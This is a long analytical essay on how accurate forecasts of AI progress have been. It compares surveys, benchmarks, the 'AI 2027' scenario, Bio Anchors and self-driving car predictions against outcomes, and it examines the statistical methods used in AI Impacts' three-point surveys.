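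This evidence does not support lengthening all forecasts of new technology by a standard factor. The same people, forecasting in the same months, gave dates that were too early for hydrogen and too late for Olympiad mathematics. Multiplying every forecast timeline by 1.4 would have improved the hydrogen forecasts but made the mathematics forecasts worse.

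## Forecasts of AI progress compared with what happened

In the 2022 tournament, AI systems improved faster than the forecasters expected. People have been predicting AI milestones since the 1950s, and the best-known early predictions were decades too early, but many made since 2016 were too late. This reversal is partly real and partly a result of scoring forecasts before all their dates have passed.

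### The founders and their colleagues

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 40 years after the forecast, so the lead-time ratio was 4. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a "really useful artificial brain" was about 20 years away. In 1962 he expected intelligent machines to set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years. His forecasts stayed roughly two decades ahead (20, 16 and 24 years). Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI research, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

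Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such forecasts to their original sources and found that people often exaggerate how extreme the forecasts were. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he did so in a passage about which jobs people would keep. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contains plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

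The founders also seem to have been more optimistic than their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later. The median answer was therefore between 1992 and 2022, and nearly six in ten respondents had proved too optimistic by 2022. But the field had already had some disappointments by 1972, so the same people might have given earlier dates in 1960.

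Only 5 of the 65 published forecasts of human-level AI that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists. Most early papers gave no date, and sceptics had less reason than optimists to publish one. After about 1973 the experts became cautious, and the collection contains only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992. The early scientists' forecasts are good evidence that a few brilliant people can be far too optimistic about their own field, but weak evidence of what AI researchers generally believed.

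### Two surveys with opposite results

In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023. The researchers had expected AI to write a high-school history essay in 2023, for example, and it did. Alexander counted six milestones that they had expected too early and six too late, and concluded that they had no consistent bias.

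Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022 with the same wording and mostly different researchers. This time, all nine milestones that arrived came earlier than the median forecast. Three of the nine had already happened when the researchers answered. An AI system had beaten professional poker players in 2019, but the researchers forecast that milestone for 2027. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and reached five more milestones, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

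Alexander suggests that researchers partly choose a wait that sounds reasonable and keep giving the same one. If a task always seems about six years away, people asked in 2016 will say 2022 and people asked in 2022 will say 2028. If it happens in 2023, the first group will look much more accurate than the second, though both reasoned in the same way. The surveys were six years apart, so a constant wait would have moved the forecast dates six years later, but the median milestone moved only three.

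### Why early arrivals dominate a first count

The contrast between the surveys is smaller than it looks, because counts made before all the forecast dates have passed overstate the share of forecasts that were too late. A forecast can be marked as too late on the day the milestone arrives, but it can be marked as too early only after the forecast date has passed.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives median dates for 100 milestones, half of them 5 years away and half 10 years away. The actual waits follow lognormal distributions with those medians and a log-standard deviation of 1. The table shows the counts someone would get at different times.

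| Years after the forecast | Milestone came before its date | Date passed without the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 0 |
| 5 | 37 | 25 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 |

After four years, the forecaster seems to have expected far too slow a pace, since thirty milestones have arrived earlier than forecast and none has been late. This bias disappears once the last forecast date has passed. Counting only the forecasts that have fallen due would remove it sooner. After five years, those are the fifty shorter forecasts, and 25 of the milestones came early and 25 came late.

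Alexander scored the 2022 survey in 2023, and the earliest median date in it was 2024. No milestone could yet have arrived later than forecast, so the fact that nine were early and none were late is little evidence of the direction of the bias. The researchers' low probabilities are better evidence. Eight of the nine milestones arrived before the date by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance of arriving. If the researchers had been well calibrated, this should eventually happen to about three of the 32 milestones. But ChatGPT alone accounted for five of the nine, so the early arrivals are largely one surprise.

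The trap also changes the result for 2016. The six milestones that arrived early all had a median forecast date of 2026. Nine others had median dates of 2022 or earlier. Of these, one arrived in the predicted year, three arrived up to a year late, and five had not arrived by 2023, including phone banking, laundry and Angry Birds. The researchers of 2016 were too optimistic on the forecasts that had come due. This sample is small and excludes the longer forecasts, and some of the missing milestones may be ones that no leading lab seriously attempted.

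The scoring also involves judgement. Alexander counts speech transcription and the reconstruction of scenes from video as achieved in one table but not in the other. By January 2027, 28 of the 32 median dates from 2016 will have passed, so a new count would almost entirely avoid the trap.

### Thirty years for a mathematics problem

The largest known error in these surveys concerns mathematics. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066. AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with 2,778 participants, who expected human-level AI one to five decades sooner than the 2022 respondents had. According to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, they still expected such theorems to take 22 years and the solution of a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, to take 27. The Clay Mathematics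 Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in December 2024, over a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The wait was under two years instead of 29, so the ratio of actual to forecast lead time was 0.06.

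This forecast, too, could be scored in 2026 only because the milestone came earlier than predicted. A forecast of 2030 for a milestone that will take until 2060 would not yet appear in any such comparison. But this selection effect can't explain such a large error. A researcher who assumed a constant hazard rate and a median of 29 years would have given about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026.

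Other forecasters expected it sooner, but not by much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which describes a group of experts who make regular forecasts about AI, reports a median forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The panel was right to consider this more likely than not, since it happened, but with a constant hazard rate the forecast implies only about a 6% chance each year. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, gave a 7% chance by December 2027, and had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

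The outcome also depends on the question's wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires an AI system to work independently and its proof to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median of its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Because of the publication requirement, that date partly depends on how long peer review takes.

### Benchmarks with a date attached

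Forecasts of a score on a fixed date avoid most of these problems, because they can turn out too high or too low and can all be checked at the same time. In a survey by AI Digest at the start of 2025, 421 people predicted AI's results for the end of that year. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI published the survey's findings.

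| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
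| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include results from OpenAI's o3 model. AI Digest added these results several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents seem to have based their forecasts on lower scores. The forecasts were good on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Respondents had unusually short timelines, but on average they slightly underestimated capabilities. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. Someone who forecasts next year's benchmarks correctly has therefore not shown that they can predict when AGI will arrive.

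The expert panel did worse over a longer period. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more than most panellists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025.

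The panel also forecast the time horizon measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that an AI system completes 80% of the time. Most panellists expected it to be three hours by the end of 2026, but AI reached that in April. Todd's forecast of six hours still seemed about right in October.

Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts predicted too little progress. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. This failed because the process had changed and the faster trend continued. Moving a forecast towards the average for its reference class can fail for the same reason. Second, Todd underestimated how much scores rise when they grow by a constant factor. If a score doubles from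 2% to 4%, the natural next step from 10% is 20%, but Todd had been thinking closer to 12%.

Todd scored these forecasts in October 2026, before some were due. The trap applies here too, because a score that was behind its forecast could still catch up, while one that had passed its forecast couldn't fall back below it. The effect is probably small, because only two months remained for the 2026 questions and Todd reported all five formal forecasts, including the three within the expected range.

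### The pace of "AI 2027"

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, measured how fast each quantity in it had moved compared with its predicted path. Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised this estimate to about 75%.

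At 65% of the pace, something due in one year takes 1.5 years, and at 75% it takes 1.3. The scenario was therefore too early, but by much less than the founders' forecasts. The pace varied widely between measures:

- **Software faults:** the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it rose to 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** OpenAI's yearly rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion predicted.
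- **Company value:** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- **Time horizons:** progress was at 104% of the pace in the group's model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had published, because the graph contained an error.

The overall figure also depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives 58–66%, while individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they chose the lower average. They also avoided the early-resolution trap by comparing every measure with its predicted value at the same date, whether it was ahead or behind.

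Some of this optimism is to be expected because, as Todd points out, *AI 2027* describes its writers' most likely course of events, and their median forecasts were later. If a duration is lognormal with a log-standard deviation of 0.6, its median is 1.4 times its mode, so a perfectly calibrated group that published the mode would typically see events take about that many times longer than the published figure.

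The choice of measure has since become even more important. In February 2026, AI's speed-up of software research was one of the measures running behind the scenario. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made the speed-up in coding its preferred basis for forecasts, because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace human programmers. By November, METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. If so, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's speed-up of progress about five months ahead of the scenario. But METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, so this measure might instead be on schedule or behind.

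### Right model, wrong input

AGI hasn't arrived, so researchers can score only the forecasts whose dates have passed. But some forecasts rest on quantities that researchers have since measured. The best example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report known as Bio Anchors, whose median date was in the early 2050s. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and also estimated how soon developers could afford it.

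The speed of that approach depends on "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it. Cotra's model and a later version by Davidson assumed that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this assumption with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025, when effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at the assumed rate and less than 12 at the measured rate.

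Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. About three quarters of the error, on a logarithmic scale, came from algorithms. Cotra expected their efficiency to improve by 30% a year, but it tripled each year. The 30% estimate relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. That is an improvement of 68% a year, but Cotra deliberately assumed slower progress because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark and a transformative system might be harder to improve.

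That was a reasonable correction for optimism, but it moved the forecast the wrong way. It accounts for about a quarter of the total error. More of the error came from the benchmark, an old and fairly easy task on which researchers had already made most of the easy gains. Cotra had said that this input had received the least research of the four main ones.

When John Crox put the measured values into Davidson's version of the model, its AGI date moved from 2043 to 2030. Before the change, the model gave less than a 10% chance to AGI arriving as early as many forecasters now consider most likely. The result shows that one number can put a forecast off by more than a decade, even when the rest of the model is sound. It doesn't show that 2030 is right, since the amount of computation that AGI needs is still a guess.

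### Capability and deployment

The 2022 tournament left open whether forecasters expect capabilities too late but deployment, meaning widespread use, too early.

Self-driving cars fit that pattern. The roboticist Rodney Brooks collected 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017 about when such cars would arrive. By the end of 2025, the dates for 18 of them had passed, and none of those 18 had come true (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). All 18 therefore have lead-time ratios above 1, and the trap does not affect this result because the dates had passed.

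Brooks published a list of more cautious dates on 1 January 2018 and now considers even those a little too optimistic overall. One date, however, was clearly too late if the prediction is read in its ordinary sense. Brooks had said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service that let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, but by 2024 Waymo, a sister company of Google, had a service in San Francisco that Brooks says "looks and feels like this".

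Brooks doesn't count it, because remote staff help the cars when they get stuck. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent staff requests to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. If remote help is allowed, an executive who in 2017 promised driverless taxis by 2020 has a lead-time ratio of 2.3, and Brooks has one of about 0.5. If it isn't, the executive's ratio is at least 3 and Brooks may yet be right.

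Waymo's service has since grown quickly. It was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from the state regulator's data that Waymo gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California that month, but that its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

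In mid-2026, Brooks scored several of his forecasts up to 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not serve 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He now counts this as correct, even if taxis that get remote help are included, because he says Waymo would have to expand fivefold in 2027. Waymo would need only three and a half times its September total to reach 50 cities, but that is still unlikely. Brooks also counts as correct his forecasts that robots would not carry parcels into houses or physically care for the elderly before 2028, since nobody has convincingly demonstrated either. Scoring a "not before" forecast early carries the opposite risk to the early-resolution trap, because a late surprise could still prove the forecast wrong.

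AI software has spread faster than forecasters expected. Todd reports that most of the expert panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. If revenue grew steadily through 2025, it reached the AI Digest survey's forecast for December about seven months into the year.

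So the pattern from climate technology doesn't hold for all deployment. A company can sell more AI over the internet without first building a fleet or getting a permit in each city, although it needs data centres. Revenue can also rise because existing customers use more, so it is a poor measure of how many people use AI.

Effects on the whole economy are slower still. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. But this is easy to forecast over a year or two, and we can't judge from it whether their dates for larger effects are too early or too late.

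### The scores side by side

The table gives lead-time ratios for the forecasts that have a usable date. The last column shows whether the date had passed when the forecast was scored, or the forecast was for a quantity that could be compared at a fixed time.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted | Outcome | Lead-time ratio | Free of the trap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon: computer is chess champion | 1957 | 1967 | 1997 | 4.0 | yes |
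| Good: explosion of machine intelligence | 1962 | 1978 | not by 2026 | at least 4.0 | yes |
| Researchers: AI wins at Angry Birds | 2016 | 2020 | not by 2023 | at least 1.6 | yes |
| Researchers: history essay | 2016 | 2023 | 2023 | about 1.0 | yes |
| Researchers: theorems for top journals | 2016 | 2066 | by 2026 | at most 0.2 | no |
| Executives: 18 self-driving forecasts | by 2017 | by 2025 | none true | above 1 | yes |
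| Brooks: driverless city taxis | 2018 | not before 2032 | 2024, with remote help | about 0.5 | no |
| Bio Anchors: yearly growth in effective compute | 2020 | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 0.54 | yes |
| Researchers: Millennium-type problem | 2023 | 2050 | September 2026 | 0.11 | no |
| Researchers: Millennium-type problem | December 2024 | 2054 | September 2026 | 0.06 | no |
| AI Digest survey: $16 billion revenue rate | start of 2025 | end of 2025 | about July 2025 | 0.6 | yes |
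| *AI 2027*: average of its measures | April 2025 | scenario's pace | 65%, later 75% | 1.5, later 1.3 | yes |
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath | August 2025 | end of 2026 | by end of 2025 | under 0.3 | no |
| Most panellists: three-hour time horizon | 2025 or early 2026 | end of 2026 | April 2026 | about 0.5 or less | no |

All the ratios below 0.5 come from forecasts that someone scored before they fell due. In the rows that avoid the trap, the recent ratios run from about 0.5 to 1.5, with some on each side of 1. The evidence that forecasters have lately expected progress to be slower than it was is therefore real, but more moderate than the mathematics results suggest. It comes mainly from revenue, two of the five AI Digest benchmarks and the growth of effective compute. The rows are also far from independent, because a few improvements in large language models account for most of the results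 since 2022.

### Company leaders

Todd compared groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that almost all had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to predict dates that were too early, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took between six and 18 months.

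That is a range of 1 to 3 in lead-time ratios, which includes the pace of *AI 2027*. These leaders have investors to attract, as the makers of cultured meat do, so the direction of their error is unsurprising and less interesting than how small Todd found it to be.

A stricter record makes the public forecasts look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. One came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The other four were too early:

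- Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.
- Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- The researcher Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

The sample is only five predictions, chosen because they attracted attention. Like Albright's test of *The Year 2000*, a list of hits and misses can't show that a forecast was too slow. It also counts a miss by three months the same as a miss by thirty years. Todd's comparison is better in that respect because it measures how late the events were. It also includes an optimistic forecast that proved right. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the coming progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

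Todd's rule was drawn from outcomes that were already known, and nobody has yet tested it on new forecasts. An 18-month period also shows the full length only of delays that ended within it, so the true ratio of actual to promised time isn't yet known for a promise that will take five years to keep. For the same reason, the rule has been checked only on short promises. Stretching "six months" to between six and 18 months fits the recent record, but that record doesn't show that "five years" should become five to 15 years.

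## Three-point answers in surveys of AI researchers

The best-known dates for human-level AI come from three-point estimates in the AI Impacts surveys. Each researcher gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The organisers fit a curve to each set of answers, average the curves, and usually quote the year in which the average reaches 50%. PERT also turns three answers into a distribution, but it treats the middle answer as the most likely duration, whereas many survey respondents give a median directly.

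### Two ways to ask

The main question in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines high-level machine intelligence as existing "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a capability milestone, because respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. It is also more demanding than most definitions of AGI, which require AI only to match people.

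Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of such machines existing to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that the machines would exist within 10, 20 and 40 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, each person kept the same format throughout to reduce confusion. Other respondents answered a second question, about when machines would be able to do every occupation, in which the longest period was 50 years instead of 40.

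| Question (2023) | Median years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Median chance within stated periods |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 5, 20 and 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Every occupation | 40, 70 and 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Researchers asked to give years for set probabilities expected a 50% chance of machines doing every task after 20 years, while those asked to give probabilities for set years expected it after 40 years. The format was assigned at random, so differences in the researchers' views are unlikely to explain the gap. The effect is systematic. About 85% of those who gave years expected a 50% chance that retail sales jobs would be automated by 2043, while the median probability for 2043 among those who gave probabilities was only 50%.

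### Three points and many curves

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers. Its density at time *t* is proportional to

*t*^(*k*−1) · e^(−*t*/θ)

where *k* sets the shape and θ the scale. With *k* = 1 it is the exponential distribution. Two adjustable numbers are enough to match two answers exactly, but usually not three.

Suppose a researcher gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving by year 10, 50% by year 30 and 90% by year 90, so that each wait is three times the one before. A lognormal curve with a median of 30 years and a log-standard deviation of 0.86 passes through all three points. A log-logistic curve does too, if the odds of arrival by year *t* are (*t*/30)², which gives 1 to 9 at year 10, even odds at year 30, and 9 to 1 at year 90. No gamma curve fits all three, because the ratio of its median to its 10th percentile is always larger than the ratio of its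 90th percentile to its median, and here both ratios are 3. A gamma curve that matches the first two answers gives a 97% chance by year 90, and one that matches the last two gives 18% by year 10.

AI Impacts chooses the gamma distribution that minimizes the sum of squared differences between the stated and fitted probabilities. In this example, that distribution is slightly off at all three points.

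| | Lognormal | Log-logistic | Best-fitting gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival within 3 years | 0.4% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Within 10 years | 10% | 10% | 13% |
| Within 30 years | 50% | 50% | 48% |
| Within 90 years | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Wait of more than 200 years | 1.3% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Mean wait | 43 years | 47 years | 39 years |

Between years 10 and 90, the lognormal and the log-logistic differ by about one percentage point, and the researcher's answers give no reason to prefer either. Outside that range, the choice of distribution matters a great deal. Under the gamma, arrival within three years is six times as likely as under the lognormal, and a wait of over 200 years is less than a tenth as likely. The gamma has a light tail, while the log-logistic has a power-law tail with an exponent of 2. A survey meant to estimate the chance of AGI in the next three years should therefore ask about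 three years directly, because an estimate read off the fitted curve depends mostly on which distribution was chosen.

The survey answers don't favour one family of curves either. The median waits for machines to do every task were 5, 20 and 50 years, and a gamma with *k* = 1.5 comes close, at 4.9, 20 and 53. For every occupation, they were 40, 70 and 100 years, which are evenly spaced and would suit a normal curve. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports waits for occupations of 50, 100 and 200 years in the 2016 survey, which double each time and would suit a lognormal. These are medians of separate answers, so perhaps no respondent gave all three. They are also round numbers, which people seem to choose for convenience, so a curve that passes exactly through them may be more precise than the opinions behind them.

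In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tested how much the fitting affected the 2023 results. Some of the individual fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted gamma gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. This was partly due to the rule for choosing the curve, which treats an error of five percentage points the same at 50% as at 99%, even though it changes the odds far more near 99%. When no gamma could match all three answers, the chosen curve often matched two and missed the 10% or the 90% answer.

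Adamczewski tried a fitting rule that penalises errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, then several other families of curves, and finally flexible curves that pass through all three points. The combined forecast hardly changed. The gamma distribution was a poor choice for some individuals, but most of the original fits were acceptable, and the dates that people quote lie in the range where the answers constrain the curves.

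### Averaging people who disagree

For each year, AI Impacts takes the mean of the probabilities on all the fitted curves. Averaging the years that people gave for a stated probability works less well, because a few enormous answers dominate the mean. For a 50% chance of machines doing every task, the median answer was 20 years and the mean was 1,310. For every occupation, the median was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

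Some statisticians recommend taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric method gives 1.0%. However, the geometric method fails when anyone answers 0% or 100%, as many respondents did, because that single answer then determines the result.

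Adamczewski used the median probability for each year, with "very low" confidence that this was better than the mean. The mean turns disagreement between researchers into uncertainty, while the median can hide it. If three researchers are each certain of the date but name years 10, 30 and 90, the mean curve rises by a third at each of those years, like the forecast of one very uncertain person. The median curve jumps from 0% to 100% at year 30, as if all three had agreed on that date.

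The other large change was to combine the questions about tasks and occupations, with equal weight for each.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks: gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations: gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions: flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

AI Impacts gives 2116 as the 50% date for occupations, while Adamczewski's table gives 2110. The new methods gave almost the same 50% dates as the old ones for each question separately, so the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes almost entirely from including occupations. The 80% date is earlier because of the median, since a mean of the two groups' curves would have reached 80% between 2110 and 2843.

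Adamczewski also recommends publishing the range of opinion, which a single curve hides. The middle half of respondents gave chances between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103. For 2080 and 2100, one large group thought full automation of occupations almost impossible and another almost certain. Their average is a moderate probability that few respondents gave.

### Every task but not every occupation

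The question about occupations defines full automation of labour as the point when people could build machines that do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task this well should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. Yet the date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The dates for a 10% chance were much closer together, at 2027 and 2037.

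No respondent had to reconcile the two answers, because 1,714 people answered the question about tasks and 774 others answered the question about occupations. The questions also differed in more than the definition. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about a surgeon's whole job may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. Nobody has separated these influences, so we can't attribute the 69-year difference to the words "task" and "occupation" alone.

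The gap is large compared with how much the forecasts changed in a year. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT was released, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought* reports the results of the 2024 survey, in which AI Impacts asked researchers nearly the same questions again. Comparisons between years are safer to rely on than any single date, because the wording probably affects the answers in the same way in every survey.

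Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six reported only the date for tasks, one reported the dates for both tasks and occupations, and the rest reported neither. A combined date would prevent this selection, but 2073 is a compromise between two answers that can't both be right, and we can't infer from it which answer the researchers would keep if they saw the two questions side by side. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable.

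### Wide ranges and shared errors

Asking for three points reveals how unsure the researchers are. The median respondent among those asked to name years for given probabilities gave a 10% chance within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50, a range that a single date of 2043 would have hidden. Adamczewski therefore suggests quoting a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103 instead of a single date.

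Averaging the fitted curves can't correct an error that the respondents share. If everyone who chooses the years makes all three waits twice as long as they should be, each curve and the average are stretched by a factor of two, and a median wait that should be 12 years comes out as 24. If the waits are half as long as they should be, the median comes out as 6. The stretched range is wider and may still include the actual date, but its centre is wrong. In PERT, a long pessimistic time pulls the mean above the most likely value. A respondent who is asked for a median and gives one has already made that adjustment, so adjusting further would require evidence that the medians themselves are biased.

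Surveying more researchers wouldn't correct a bias they share. With 1,714 answers, the average curve is already a precise estimate of what such researchers would say on average, and the confidence interval that AI Impacts drew around it measures only that precision. The interval is far narrower than the range of individual opinions, and it would be just as narrow if everyone were wrong in the same direction.

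Who takes part could also bias the dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers with high hopes for their field. AI Impacts tried to limit this by writing to every author it could reach from six publication venues, keeping the invitation vague and paying those who answered. 15% responded. Its comparison with people who didn't respond gives some evidence of the opposite bias. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were only 84% as likely to take part as the average, and those who did expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. Correcting for that would make the forecast date earlier, though probably not by much.

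Even strong disagreement among forecasters doesn't guarantee that the truth lies in the middle. When the expert panel forecast in 2025 whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, a quarter of its members put the chance at 30% or less and another quarter at 81% or more. At a constant hazard rate, even 81% implies only about a 10% chance each year. In 2026, Levent Alpöge, working with Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. One surprise can't prove that the whole panel was biased, but averaging its forecasts could not have removed such a bias.

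Correcting these forecasts requires comparing past forecasts with outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that experts are hard to calibrate on AGI because they have no record of forecasting it, but they do have a record on smaller milestones. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks in the same three-point format, with around 250 estimates for each, and many of the tasks had also been in the earlier surveys. AI Impacts could compare those answers with what happened and adjust the curves, much as Trietsch and Baker adjust a firm's new estimates by its past overruns, but its published method doesn't include this step. The adjustment would assume that researchers misjudge the arrival of machines that can do everything by the same factor as they misjudged poker and history essays. AI Impacts advises readers to treat the forecasts as "rough estimates".

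## Whether AI timelines should be lengthened to correct for optimism

The argument for moving AI dates later has three premises:

1. Forecasts of new technologies usually give dates that are too early.
2. Forecasts of AGI are of the same kind.
3. Past errors are stable enough to show how large the next one will be.

If all three premises hold, someone who hears that AGI is four years away should expect it to take longer. The premises have to establish the size of the correction as well as its direction. The argument also works only if forecasters haven't already allowed for their own optimism, and some have.

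### The dates to be corrected

In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast when AGI would exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

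So a person who held exactly these expert views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and would reach 50% only in the late 2050s.

Some people at the leading companies expect AGI much sooner. Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). Digg reported in November that Shane Legg, another founder, gives a provisional 65% chance to "minimal AGI" before 2028, his term for an agent that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait, and gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published the same month.

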